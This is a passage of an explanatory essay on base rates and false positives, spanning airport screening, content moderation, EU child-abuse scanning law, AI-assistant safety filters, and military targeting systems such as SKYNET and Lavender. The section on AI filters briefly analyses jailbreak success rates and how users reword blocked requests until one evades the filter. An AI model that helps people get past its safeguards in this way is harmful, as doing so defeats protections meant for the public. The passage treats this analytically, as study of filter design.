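| Two checks, 1.8 then 1.57 | 39 | 211 | 1,440 |

The second check more than doubles the number of positives caught if it has its own threshold, but achieves almost nothing if it uses the threshold that suits the whole population. Its benefit is equivalent to avoiding about 380 false alarms, spread over some 3,650 second checks, so each check has to be less than about a tenth as burdensome as a false alarm. It can't recover the 42 positives that the first check missed, so the first threshold should be much more lenient than 2.96.

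These results depend on the two checks making different mistakes. If the second checker repeats the first verdict in one case in ten, false alarms rise from 211 to 549 and the total cost rises to 1,740, which removes nearly four-fifths of the gain. If this happens in one case in five, the total cost is 2,040, and it would be better to flag nobody.

Two positive laboratory tests in a row can still leave a lot of doubt. Swets and colleagues describe HIV screening of a company's employees, about 0.3% of whom are infected. An employee who tests positive on both the screening test and the more accurate confirmatory test has only a 13% chance of being infected. The two results together multiply the odds of infection by about 50, but raising the chance to 50% would require multiplying them by more than 300.

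The National Research Council knew of no test more accurate than the polygraph that could serve as a second stage after it. Repeating the polygraph is a poor substitute, because someone who is anxious about the first examination will probably be anxious about the next. The council also warned against showing examiners their colleagues' earlier verdicts. Examiners who saw them would agree more often, which would look like reliability, but the final decision would probably be less accurate.

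This problem is acute in facial recognition because false matches are people who look like someone on the watchlist, so an officer who compares the same two pictures is likely to see the resemblance too. A name, a document or a fingerprint is a far more independent check, but it helps only if the officer accepts it. South West Londoner reports that officers held a man named Thompson for 30 minutes and threatened him with arrest after a false match, although he had shown them several identity documents. By contrast, London officers stopped six people after false alerts in the year to September 2025, and the Metropolitan Police says each conversation took less than five minutes.

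Searches of stored images after a crime have the same weakness. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises an inspectorate's report on them. The report found that some investigators didn't know a match was only a lead, and that some acted on matches without enough further enquiries.

### People miss what they rarely see

Human checkers also have thresholds, and they change them without being told to when targets become rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for a tool among other objects in cluttered pictures, a laboratory version of searching luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They also gave up sooner when tools were rare.

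Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When radiologists read the same 100 cases as a separate set, half of them positive, they missed 12%.

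The cost-based rule recommends a higher threshold when positives become rarer, so volunteers who miss more targets need not be careless. If their impressions were normally distributed, going from 7% to 30% missed means raising the threshold by about 0.95 standard deviations. For the same fall in the base rate, the correct threshold in the running example rises by 2.3. But an airport considers a missed bomb vastly worse than a needless bag search, and a screener who has never seen a bomb but has annoyed many passengers may come to weigh the two differently.

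Telling people to be more careful doesn't seem to be enough. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues concluded that when targets are rare, searchers change their threshold for reporting one but can still tell targets from other objects just as well. Several attempts to shift the threshold back failed, but a short burst of practice with many targets and full feedback worked. The volunteers then kept a more lenient threshold for a while, even though targets were rare again.

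Letting people correct their answers may reduce misses in easy searches. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found that most of the increase in misses for rare targets disappeared when volunteers could take back their last answer, which suggests that many misses were hasty key presses. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that in a harder, luggage-like search, volunteers who could correct their answers still missed many rare targets.

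Airports use a related remedy called *threat image projection*. The X-ray machine occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the image of a real bag, then displays a message that it was a test. This raises the base rate that screeners experience. If they respond by adopting a more lenient threshold, they will also open more harmless bags. The inserted pictures also allow airports to measure sensitivity, because real threats are too rare to use for this. The measured sensitivity will be too high if the pictures are easier to spot than real threats.

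AI assistance also changes the searcher's threshold. In Kunar (2022), *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants searched mammograms with cues from a computer. Accurate cues helped, but when the computer was wrong, participants missed more cancers and raised more false alarms. They missed fewer cancers when they searched the image themselves before seeing the cues.

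When a system is nearly always right, its mistakes are the rare targets that human checkers have to find. An officer in London sees about 200 true alerts for every false one, and probably learns to expect that the person in front of the camera is the person on the list. People who approve a machine's proposals in bulk, including those who review proposed military targets, are drawn toward the same expectation. Mixing known false alerts in with the real ones would show how often checkers catch them. Having checkers record their own judgement before they see the machine's would make the two checks more independent.

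## Content moderation: base rates that change daily and respond to the filter

On a social network, a news event or a new scam can multiply violations overnight, whereas the targets of airport screening are extremely rare but about as common one week as the next. Users whose posts are removed also soon learn to word later ones differently. A platform therefore needs up-to-date estimates of the base rate and has to work out whether violations have become rarer or only harder to recognise.

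### Several thresholds on one score

Large platforms use one risk score for several decisions. They remove posts with very high scores automatically, send those in the middle to human reviewers and leave the rest up. *Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence in Online Platforms* (Leipus, 2026) points out that keeping the score separate from the decision lets a platform change its thresholds without retraining the model.

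Each threshold has its own action probability. The running example assigns a loss of 20 to leaving up a violation, 1 to any review, and 10 to wrongly removing a harmless post, and assumes that reviewers are always right. Reviewing a post is then better than leaving it up if its chance of being a violation is above 5%, and removing it without review is better still above 90%. The table shows what happens per 10,000 posts if the base rate jumps from 1% to 5%.

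| Base rate and thresholds | Review above | Remove above | Reviews | Violations left up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, correct thresholds | 1.83 | 4.40 | 390 | 43 |
| 5%, old thresholds | 1.83 | 4.40 | 600 | 215 |
| 5%, correct thresholds | 1.00 | 3.57 | 1,900 | 79 |

Both thresholds should fall by the same amount, but this gives reviewers nearly five times as much work. A platform that can't find enough reviewers should assign a higher cost to each review. At a cost of 3, the range for review narrows to probabilities between 15% and 70%, so the platform leaves up more doubtful posts and removes more posts without human review.

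### Rare in traffic, common in the training data

*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2024) cites a Facebook figure of about 2 posts in 1,000 containing hate speech. The share is much higher among posts that users report. If users are 100 times as likely to report a post with hate speech as one without it, 17% of reported posts contain hate speech.

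Training sets tend to come from reported and flagged posts, because reviewers have already labelled them. Leipus warns that when platforms over-sample suspicious items, the share of violations can be orders of magnitude too high. Correcting the odds for the true base rate solves only part of the problem, because harmless posts that somebody reported, like healthy patients referred to a specialist clinic, probably look more like violations than ordinary harmless posts do.

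A platform can also underestimate the base rate by measuring it after the filter has run. In the running example, at a base rate of 1%, the threshold of 1.8 removes 58% of violations, and only 0.44% of the remaining posts are violations. A team that mistook 0.44% for the base rate would raise the threshold, which would let more violations through and raise its next estimate. The threshold would eventually settle at about 2.1, and the cost would be about 5% higher than necessary. This error is milder than estimating the base rate from confirmed flags alone, and the team can avoid it by adding the removed violations back into the count.

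### Pinterest's daily measurement

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest has measured prevalence every day for more than a year. They define it as the share of *views* that go to violating content, so a post with a million views counts a million times as much as a post with one. The method has three steps:

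1. Give each post a weight, such as its number of views multiplied by a risk score from an existing safety model. Draw posts at random with chances proportional to their weights.
2. Have a language model label each sampled post from its text and images, following a policy description that experts have reviewed.
3. Divide each post's contribution by its chance of being drawn, which undoes the preference for risky posts.

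With a label of 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and sums over the sampled posts, the estimate is

prevalence = Σ(views × label / chance of being drawn) / Σ(views / chance of being drawn)

Posts with no risk score yet get the day's median score, and a small constant in the weight gives every viewed post some chance of selection.

Suppose a million posts have one view each. The safety model gives 10,000 of them a score of 0.5, and 20% of these are violations. It gives the rest a score of 0.01, and 0.1% of these are violations, so the overall prevalence is about 0.3%. A simple random sample of 1,000 posts would contain about three violations, while a sample of the same size weighted by score would contain about 68.

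A risky post is 50 times as likely to be sampled as a low-scoring one, so each sampled risky post represents about 30 posts, while each sampled low-scoring post represents about 1,490.

In this example, the weighted sample contains 23 times as many violations, but the variance of the estimate falls only by about half, because a third of all violations have low scores and finding a single one of them raises the estimate by 0.15 percentage points. If a better safety model left only one violation per 10,000 low-scoring posts, the weighted sample would be as precise as a random sample with about ten times as many labels.

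In three policy areas, Pinterest's weighted samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day for each policy, Dobi and colleagues expect an 80% chance of detecting a week-to-week change of 5% to 6.5%. They call this a best case because it assumes errors on different days are independent.

Pinterest also compared the language model with human reviewers on posts that policy experts had labelled. The model's accuracy was within about 3.2% of the reviewers', and its F1 within about 0.5%, both in relative terms. It cost less than a tenth as much. Pinterest still sends a random share of each day's posts to human reviewers.

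That check is reassuring about typical posts but weak for a rare violation, because harmless posts wrongly labelled as violations inflate the estimate. The same happens when people label the sample. If these errors double the estimate, a real doubling of violations raises it by only 50%. The weighting corrects for how Pinterest chose the posts, but not for labelling errors. Dobi and colleagues describe the Rogan–Gladen correction for these errors, but prefer to keep the main figure simple and monitor the labeller's error rates separately. Pinterest keeps its actual prevalence figures confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much this matters.

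### Meta's recalibration

Meta has many risk models, some learned from data and some written by hand, and their reliability shifts as violations change. *Bandits for Online Calibration* describes how the company combines them into a single score that ranks posts for human review. A *contextual bandit*, an algorithm that tries different choices and learns which work best in which circumstances, keeps adjusting how much each model counts toward the score. Meta credits it with a 13% gain on its main measure of how well moderation works.

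That measure is Meta's own, so the 13% can't be converted into sensitivity or precision. Ranking also solves a different problem from setting a threshold. A better ranking puts the worst posts at the front of the queue, but it doesn't show how many violations are among the posts reviewers never reach. A platform still needs a sample like Pinterest's to estimate that number.

### "Accuracy" under the Digital Services Act

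The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Wei and colleagues object that the Act doesn't define accuracy or say which data to measure it on, so a platform could choose whichever figure makes its filter look best. For example, if 2 posts in 1,000 are violations, a filter that removes nothing is 99.8% accurate.

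They argue, partly on legal grounds, that the Act should be read to mean precision and recall (also called sensitivity). A false alarm interferes with somebody's freedom of expression, and a miss leaves up content that the law is meant to keep off the platform, so regulators need to see the two errors separately. A single score such as F1 would not show whether a platform removes too much or too little.

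Precision is fairly cheap to measure, because reviewers only have to check removed posts. Recall also requires the total number of violations. Suppose a platform has 10 million posts, of which 0.2% are violations, and its filter removes 12,000 posts with a precision of 90%:

violations removed = 12,000 × 90% = 10,800

recall = 10,800 / 20,000 = 54%

The remaining 9,200 violations are among almost 10 million posts, so a random sample of 10,000 of those posts would contain about nine. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend grouping posts by classifier score and sampling each group separately, which gives an unbiased estimate from fewer labels. When they tried to report recall for part of Reddit, they found several ways to do so that were consistent with the Act's wording. Platforms' figures may not be comparable until regulators choose one.

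### Scanning private messages

Some companies scan private messages for child sexual abuse material, and the number of false flags depends heavily on the technology they use. *Hash matching* compares a digital fingerprint of each image with fingerprints of known abuse images. Classifiers look for new abuse images or for *grooming*, in which an adult approaches a child for sexual purposes.

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) gives some idea of the base rate. Microsoft scanned 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified just over 26,000 as abuse material, or about one in 370,000. The true share is higher by whatever the tools missed. The table applies this rate to a billion images, which gives about 2,700 positives, and assumes that the tool catches them all.

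| False-positive rate | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 21% |
| 1 in 37 million | 27 | 99% |
| 1 in 50 billion | 0.02 | almost 100% |

The last row is the estimate the Commission quotes for PhotoDNA, the most widely used hash-matching tool. The first row is the rate it quotes for a classifier from Thorn, a child-protection organisation, which can be set to "a 99% precision rate", "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". Both numbers can be true only if at least 9% of the images are positive. In Microsoft's traffic, the same false-positive rate would give about 370 false flags for each true one. If the real base rate were ten times as high, precision would still be under 3%.

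Human review removes most false flags, but it exposes private pictures and still lets some false reports through. A false-positive rate of 0.1% on Microsoft's 9.6 billion items would flag 9.6 million innocent items. At 30 seconds each, about 45 full-time reviewers could check them in a year, so the labour is affordable. But strangers would see millions of people's private pictures. If the reviewers wrongly confirmed even 1% of the flagged innocent items, they would report 96,000 innocent items alongside 26,000 real ones. A provider can set a stricter threshold, but it would then miss more new material.

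Published error rates don't settle how often this happens, because each company divides by something different.

| Company | Error ratio, 2024 | What the ratio counts |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.54% | Hash matches that reviewers did not confirm |
| Meta | 0.12% | Items restored after an appeal, out of all items acted on |
| Yubo | 13% | Grooming flags on which moderators took no action |
| Microsoft | none | Too little data, according to the company |

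Google's and Yubo's ratios are one minus precision. Meta's ratio leaves out wrongly accused users who didn't appeal. Google had 10 errors among 1,834 matches. If chance matches occur once in 50 billion items, it would have had to scan about 500 billion items to get that many by chance, so other causes, such as wrong entries in the database, probably matter more.

### How many reports prove relevant

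Companies send their reports to a US clearing house, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes them to police around the world. Germany's federal police, the BKA, received 205,728 of these reports in 2024, according to a joint statement with the interior ministry and the abuse commissioner (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025). Of these, 106,353 (52%) were relevant under German criminal law. The share was about the same in 2023, when 89,336 reports were relevant (Bundestag, 2025). The BKA passed on about 16,000 cases to state authorities in 2024, according to heise online's *Sexual abuse*.

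The figures measure the work that reaches the police. The 52% is not the scanners' precision, because an image can match the database correctly and still break no German law, and the reports also cover social media and gaming platforms. Nor does 16,000 out of 205,728 mean that 92% were wrong, since one case can combine several reports about the same user. In Denmark, reports rose from 7,556 in 2022 to 10,918 in 2024, while the number of cases police opened fell from 2,474 to 2,097.

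Report counts are also a poor measure of how common abuse is. EU-related reports from chat, messaging and email services fell by 59% between 2023 and 2024, and the clearing house attributes this partly to services that adopted end-to-end encryption and stopped looking for abuse.

### The law in the EU in late 2026

EU privacy rules bar companies from scanning private messages unless a special law allows it. The last such law expired on 3 April 2026, after a vote of 311 to 228 against extending it (European Parliament, *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*, 2026). Google, Microsoft, Meta and Snapchat said they would keep scanning (The Star, *EU warns urgent to patch legal gap on online child sex abuse*, 2026).

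The replacement, *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), followed in July. It allows voluntary scanning until 3 April 2028, but not of end-to-end encrypted messages or audio. A person must confirm new material and suspected grooming before a company reports them. Companies must also publish the number and ratio of false positives for each technology. *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026) gives 1 February 2027 as the start date for this requirement. These figures will be most useful if companies also publish the number of items scanned, flagged and confirmed.

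Negotiators hope to agree on a permanent law on 8 December. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, reports that Parliament wants to allow searches only of specific users, with a judge's approval and for known material. At least nine governments want to let companies search for known images, new images and grooming, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). The negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted messages. But Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reports that the Irish presidency of the Council now proposes dropping the explicit protection for these messages, which the German Bar Association fears could allow scanning on people's own devices before encryption.

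Supporters of scanning stress the harm done when abuse material is missed. The Commission says the available data show that thousands of children have been identified and millions of images and videos removed from circulation, which reduces further harm to victims from the spread of such material. It admits that the data are insufficient to determine whether scanning is proportionate, but sees no sign that it is disproportionate. Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse* reports that Europol's director expressed grave concern when the old law was about to expire.

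Critics answer that nobody has shown how many convictions result. In *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*, Breyer (2026), who campaigns against scanning, publicises an open letter from nearly 600 scientists calling on the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning. The German Bar Association argues that mass surveillance doesn't become lawful because companies do it voluntarily. In *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, Meister (2026) found that the BKA still received more than 10,000 reports a month after the law expired. That is weak evidence that police can do without scanning, since the largest companies had said they would continue it.

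The base-rate argument against scanning is strong for new images and grooming but weak for known images, where objections have to rest mainly on privacy. Parliament's approach would also raise the base rate. If 1% of a suspect's images were illegal, a classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.1% could reach about 91% precision. But police would first need a reason to suspect someone, and at present that reason is often a report from a scanner.

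### Filters on AI assistants

Developers of AI assistants face similar base rates. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. With about 800 million weekly users, the first figure corresponds to 1.2 million people. Applied to messages, the test from the first section (95% sensitivity, 5% false-positive rate) would have a precision of 0.9%. That precision may be acceptable if a flag only adds a helpline number to the answer, but not if it results in police being sent.

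In early 2025, Anthropic reported that its filter against questions about weapons of mass destruction cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial attack prompts from 86% to 4.4% and raised the refusal rate on a sample of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026, it reported a refusal rate of 0.05% for a newer version. If one real request in 100,000 were dangerous, a million requests would include ten dangerous ones, while the first version would make about 3,800 extra refusals and the newer one about 500. The newer version's precision would therefore be at most 2%, which is enough for declining to answer but far too low for banning or reporting someone without further review.

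OpenAI said in August 2025 that human reviewers could refer a user to the police if they found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, but that it was not referring cases of self-harm. In February 2026, after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, it confirmed that it had banned the attacker's account in June 2025 without alerting the police, because the case had not met its threshold. It then loosened the criteria to let reviewers refer someone who hadn't discussed a target, a method and a time.

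A company may well be right to lower its threshold after one terrible miss, but a single case doesn't show how far to lower it. Suppose 80 of 800 million users are planning an attack. A rule that wrongly refers one harmless user in 100,000 would refer 8,000 innocent people to the police, or at least 100 for every attacker it catches. The public hears about the misses, while wrongful referrals mostly stay private, so a company that reacts only to public cases will keep lowering its threshold.

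### Users who learn the filter

People whose requests are blocked can reword them and try again. If a filter stops 95% of dangerous requests and each new wording has an independent chance of getting through, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. These attempts also raise the measured base rate, because one person accounts for 20 dangerous messages. Counting people as well as messages helps distinguish repeated attempts from a rise in the number of dangerous users.

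People copy wordings that get past the filter, so violations begin to look like harmless content. Suppose that in the running example the base rate stays at 1%, but the average score of positives falls from 2 to 1. At the threshold of 1.8, sensitivity drops from 58% to 21%. Flags per 10,000 cases fall only from 414 to 377. If the Rogan–Gladen formula still uses the old sensitivity of 58%, it converts 377 flags to a base rate of 0.3%. Violations would seem to have fallen by two-thirds when their number had not changed.

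Moving the threshold barely helps. The best threshold for the new scores is 2.1, with a loss of about 1,910 per 10,000 cases, compared with 1,930 for the old threshold and 2,000 for flagging nothing. The platform has to retrain the classifier on the new wordings, which it must first find among posts with low scores.

Pinterest's method can find violating posts with low risk scores, because every viewed post has some chance of selection and the language model labels the post without relying on its risk score. But the estimate becomes noisier as people adapt to the filter. In the million-post example, if the share of violations among low-scoring posts rises from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, the weighted sample goes from being as precise as a random sample ten times its size to being as precise as one twice its size. A sudden widening of the confidence interval can therefore be an early sign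 that people have learned to evade the filter.

Some offenders who know which services scan messages move to encrypted ones instead. This lowers the base rate on the scanned services, and therefore the precision of flags there. The company sees fewer violations, but the total amount of abuse may not have changed.

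## Military targeting: unknown base rates and irreversible errors

Unlike the mistaken removal of a social media post, an air strike on the wrong person can't be undone. Often nobody finds out afterwards who the person was, so armies have very little evidence about how often their targeting classifiers are wrong.

### How a system scores people

A military decision-support system proposes people or objects to attack and leaves the decision to a person. In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf (2025) divides the process into stages. Commanders first decide which classes of people they may lawfully attack, such as the members of an armed group. The system then estimates who belongs to those classes, and it or another tool locates those people.

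Members of armed groups often wear no uniform, so the system relies on *proxy features*, which tend to accompany membership but don't make anyone a lawful target. Reported examples from Gaza include sharing a chat group with a known militant and frequently changing phones or addresses. Each feature is weak evidence alone, so the system combines many into a score. In Wolf's hypothetical example, someone with all ten proxy features has a 90% chance of being a member, and someone with nine has about an 80% chance.

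Scoring a whole population requires data on nearly everyone in it. In Defense One's *Researchers sound alarm on dual-use AI for defense*, Meredith Whittaker of the Signal Foundation says Ukraine can't build such a system partly because it lacks such detailed data on Russia's population.

Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) describes a 2023 presentation by an Israeli intelligence officer about a tool "for finding new terrorists". The tool used *positive-unlabelled learning*, which trains a model on known members and a much larger group of people whose status nobody has established. If the known members are a random sample of all members,

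P(known member | features) = share of members who are known × P(member | features)

The model estimates the probability that a person is one of the known members. This is enough to rank people, but converting it into a probability of membership requires the group's total size. Suppose an army has identified 1,000 members and the model gives someone a 5% chance of being one of them. If the group has 10,000 members, that person's chance of membership is 50%. If it has 5,000, the chance is 25%. This calculation assumes that the known members are a random sample of the group, which they probably are not, since senior or careless members are easier to find.

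### Why testing is weakest here

A hospital eventually learns which patients had sepsis, and an army should in principle learn whom its strikes killed. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from a British defence think tank, explains that analysts normally make this assessment after a strike and that the results should go back into the models. Without this feedback, a model repeats its mistakes and may get worse as conditions change. Press reports claim that Israel dropped these assessments for junior militants. According to Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones*, records show that officials classified the vast majority of people killed in US drone strikes as "unknown".

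Mistakes are easier to discover when soldiers detain people. Lieber Institute's *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* cites whistleblowers who said that facial recognition at checkpoints in Gaza had flagged civilians as wanted militants and led to wrongful arrests. Detainees' cases could provide some of the missing labels, but detainees are unlikely to be typical of everyone the system flags.

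The population also changes during a war. Fighters die, flee or stop using phones, and civilians move. Human Rights Watch found what appears to be Israeli operational data online, with population figures that matched a ten-year-old census. Displaced civilians change phones and addresses, so they begin to show features that the system associates with militants. The base rate and the false-positive rate can therefore both change, and an army without labels has no good way to tell how much each has changed.

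### SKYNET

The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces leaked slides from June 2012 about an experiment at the US National Security Agency (NSA). Analysts tried to identify couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders by how people in Pakistan used their phones and travelled. For each of seven known couriers, they trained a model on the other six and 100,000 randomly chosen phone users, then checked whether the model could find the one left out. They assumed that none of the random users was a target.

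The table shows the false-positive rate when the model misses half the couriers, and how many of the 55 million phone users the NSA scanned would be wrongly flagged at that rate. The last column shows how many of the 500 highest-scoring users the NSA was already monitoring.

| Method | False-positive rate | False flags in 55 million | Already monitored, of top 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50% | 27.5 million | 0.64 |
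| Similarity to the average courier | 20% | 11 million | not given |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 0.18% | 99,000 | 5 |
| Random forest with extra training data | 0.008% | 4,400 | 21 |

Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) published the projection that the model would wrongly flag 99,000 people. Even the best version would wrongly flag about 4,400. If Pakistan had 1,000 of the couriers the model was looking for, it would find 500 of them, with a precision of 10%. There would have to be 8,800 couriers for half the flags to be correct.

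The false-positive rate is better measured than the sensitivity. Eight false alarms among 100,000 users are compatible with roughly 1,900 to 8,700 false alarms in the whole population, provided the sample was representative. But finding three or four of seven couriers is compatible with a true sensitivity from about 10% to 90%. The seven also worked for the same leadership, and the slides show their phone use was mostly similar, so the model might do much worse on couriers from another network.

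The extra training data came from phone numbers in intelligence reports that contained the word "courier". Analysts kept only the numbers with "interesting" travel patterns, so the model may have learned to detect travel more than couriers. The highest-scoring user who had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore was Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The Intercept's *U.S. Government Designated Prominent Al Jazeera Journalist* (2015) reports that Zaidan had interviewed Osama bin Laden and was already on a US watch list as a member of al-Qaeda. He "absolutely" denied being a member. A reporter who travels to meet militants is a hard negative, a non-courier whose phone data resembles a courier's, and a random sample of 100,000 phone users may not contain any.

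The slides present the 21 monitored users among the 500 as a sign that the work was "on the right track". That is about 33 times as many as expected by chance, so the scores were informative. But the other 479 were not under surveillance, and people under surveillance are not necessarily couriers.

Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* summarises the best-known criticism, by the data scientist Patrick Ball, who called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic" because of a flaw in how it trained the model. The headline goes well beyond the evidence. US drone strikes had killed 2,500 to 4,000 people since 2004, eight years before the slides. Even the low estimate of 4,400 false flags exceeds that total, so the US can't have attacked everyone the model flagged.

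It is still unclear how the NSA used the output, and the slides label the results preliminary. Just Security considers it unlikely that SKYNET selected targets alone, and more likely that phone data were one source among several. The Intercept's *SKYNET* documents include a second presentation, which lists the courier models alongside other analyses and shows a step where analysts sort the results. The NSA declined to answer The Intercept's questions. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", so it is plausible that the output played a role in some strikes.

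### Lavender

*Lavender* (Abraham, 2024) described an Israeli system that reportedly gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Abraham's sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said that the system flagged as many as 37,000 people and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023.

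About two weeks into the war, according to these sources, staff checked a random sample of several hundred flagged people by hand and judged that 90% had been flagged correctly. The army then let officers adopt the system's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each suspected junior militant to confirm that the target was male. This check could catch a woman flagged by mistake, but not a civilian man. The same officer said that most errors happened when a militant had passed a phone to a son, a brother or another man.

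Officers under pressure for more targets reportedly lowered the cut-off when too few people scored above it. The definition of a Hamas operative also widened at times to include police and civil defence workers. Someone who worked with the team that trained the system said its training data included employees of the Hamas-run internal security ministry.

The Israeli military rejects this account. In a statement last updated in October 2026 (IDF, 2024), it describes Lavender as a database that organises existing intelligence. It says an entry can't be the sole basis for treating someone as a target, that an analyst must identify each target, and that an authorised officer must approve it. In an earlier statement, quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it also denied that Lavender was a list of operatives whom the army could attack.

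Public evidence doesn't settle the dispute. The 2023 presentation shows that Israeli intelligence had a tool that scored people, though Human Rights Watch can't confirm that it was Lavender. RUSI thinks the number of targets makes thorough human analysis of each one less likely. But both accounts could be correct, because the military is describing its written procedures, Abraham's sources are describing what happened in those weeks, and practice can differ from procedure.

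### What the 10% means

The reported 10% is the share of flagged people who were flagged wrongly, or one minus precision. If 37,000 people were flagged, about 33,300 were flagged correctly and 3,700 wrongly. A false-positive rate of 10% would instead mean that 10% of all civilians were flagged. With some 2.3 million people in Gaza, that would produce about 227,000 false flags, six times the size of the reported list. The reported figures imply a false-positive rate of about 0.16% among all civilians, or several times that among adult men.

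If the sample contained 300 people, sampling error alone means the number of wrong flags could be anywhere from about 2,600 to 5,100. The labels are a bigger source of doubt, because the staff who checked the sample judged from intelligence records and may have counted a police officer as an operative. The sample also contains no information about militants the system missed. People just above the cut-off were probably less likely to be militants than the 90% average.

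The 10% also applies only to the population and threshold at the time of the check. The next table is an illustration, not an estimate of what happened in Gaza. It assumes that the army scores the same population again with the same threshold.

| Situation | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 33,300 | 3,700 | 10% |
| Half as many identifiable fighters | 16,650 | 3,700 | 18% |
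| The same, with civilians twice as likely to be flagged | 16,650 | 7,400 | 31% |

The situation in the second row could arise if fighters die in ground combat, flee or stop using their phones. Strikes on flagged people wouldn't have this effect by themselves, since they would kill correctly and wrongly flagged people alike. The third row adds displaced civilians who begin to resemble militants.

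When militants become rarer, the threshold should rise. An army that demands a fixed number of targets a day will instead lower it, as happens when review capacity is fixed. Suppose the lower threshold adds 10,000 people to the original list, of whom 60% are militants. The share of people wrongly listed rises from 10% to 16% across the whole list, but it is 40% among those added.

### Can a threshold express the law?

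Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the protection of civilians in war, requires armies to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. States disagree about how strict this rule is. An earlier edition of the US Defense Department's law-of-war manual, quoted by Just Security, denied that any such legal presumption existed, partly because it might require more certainty than is possible in war. The department added a presumption of this kind when it revised the manual in July 2023. The International Committee of the Red Cross takes a middle position, that an army in doubt must carefully assess whether there are enough indications to justify an attack.

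Neither the treaty nor Wolf gives a probability at which doubt ends. One could be derived by weighing the harms of the two errors. Requiring a 90% probability that someone is a fighter before attacking would treat killing a civilian by mistake as nine times as bad as leaving a fighter alone. But the law forbids deliberate attacks on civilians whatever the military gain, and it sets no such ratio for mistaken ones. Doubt also depends on what an army could still find out. A threshold on the score treats two people with a 90% chance of being militants alike, even if one score follows weeks of investigation and the other rests on a phone record that an analyst could check in an hour.

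Article 57 of the protocol addresses this difference by requiring those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not a civilian. Wolf considers this duty probably binding on all states as customary law, and argues that it applies to every stage, including the choice of features and cut-off. The word "feasible" allows an army to weigh the civilians a precaution would save against its military drawbacks, such as delay or missed targets.

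Error rates matter a great deal to this judgement, and Wolf lists measuring them first among possible precautions. (Wolf's "rate of false positives" often means the share of flagged people who are civilians.) Suppose an extra check catches half of all wrong flags. In the illustration, it would spare five civilians per 100 flagged people at first, and nine after the number of identifiable fighters halves. A check that was too burdensome to be legally required can therefore become required when the base rate falls, but an army that never remeasures its share of wrong flags wouldn't know that.

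*Proportionality*, a separate rule, forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Abraham's sources said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant and, on several occasions, more than 100 for a senior commander. The Israeli military says it assesses each strike individually. According to RUSI, US forces in Iraq and Afghanistan also used a numerical cut-off for expected civilian deaths.

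Misidentification makes any such limit looser than it appears. If each strike kills its target and 15 civilians, and 10% of targets are themselves civilians, about 16.8 civilians die for each militant. If 18% of targets are civilians, the figure rises to about 18.5. These ratios are relevant to proportionality but don't decide it, because the data don't include the value of killing a particular militant at a particular moment. The Lieber Institute post argues that the assessment requires human judgement, and warns that a misleadingly high confidence score can anchor a commander's view.

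A numerical threshold is most defensible as a *minimum*. An army could forbid attacks on anyone below a stated probability and still require verification and a separate proportionality assessment for everyone above it. In the reported use of Lavender, by contrast, a high score replaced verification.

### The comparison with human error

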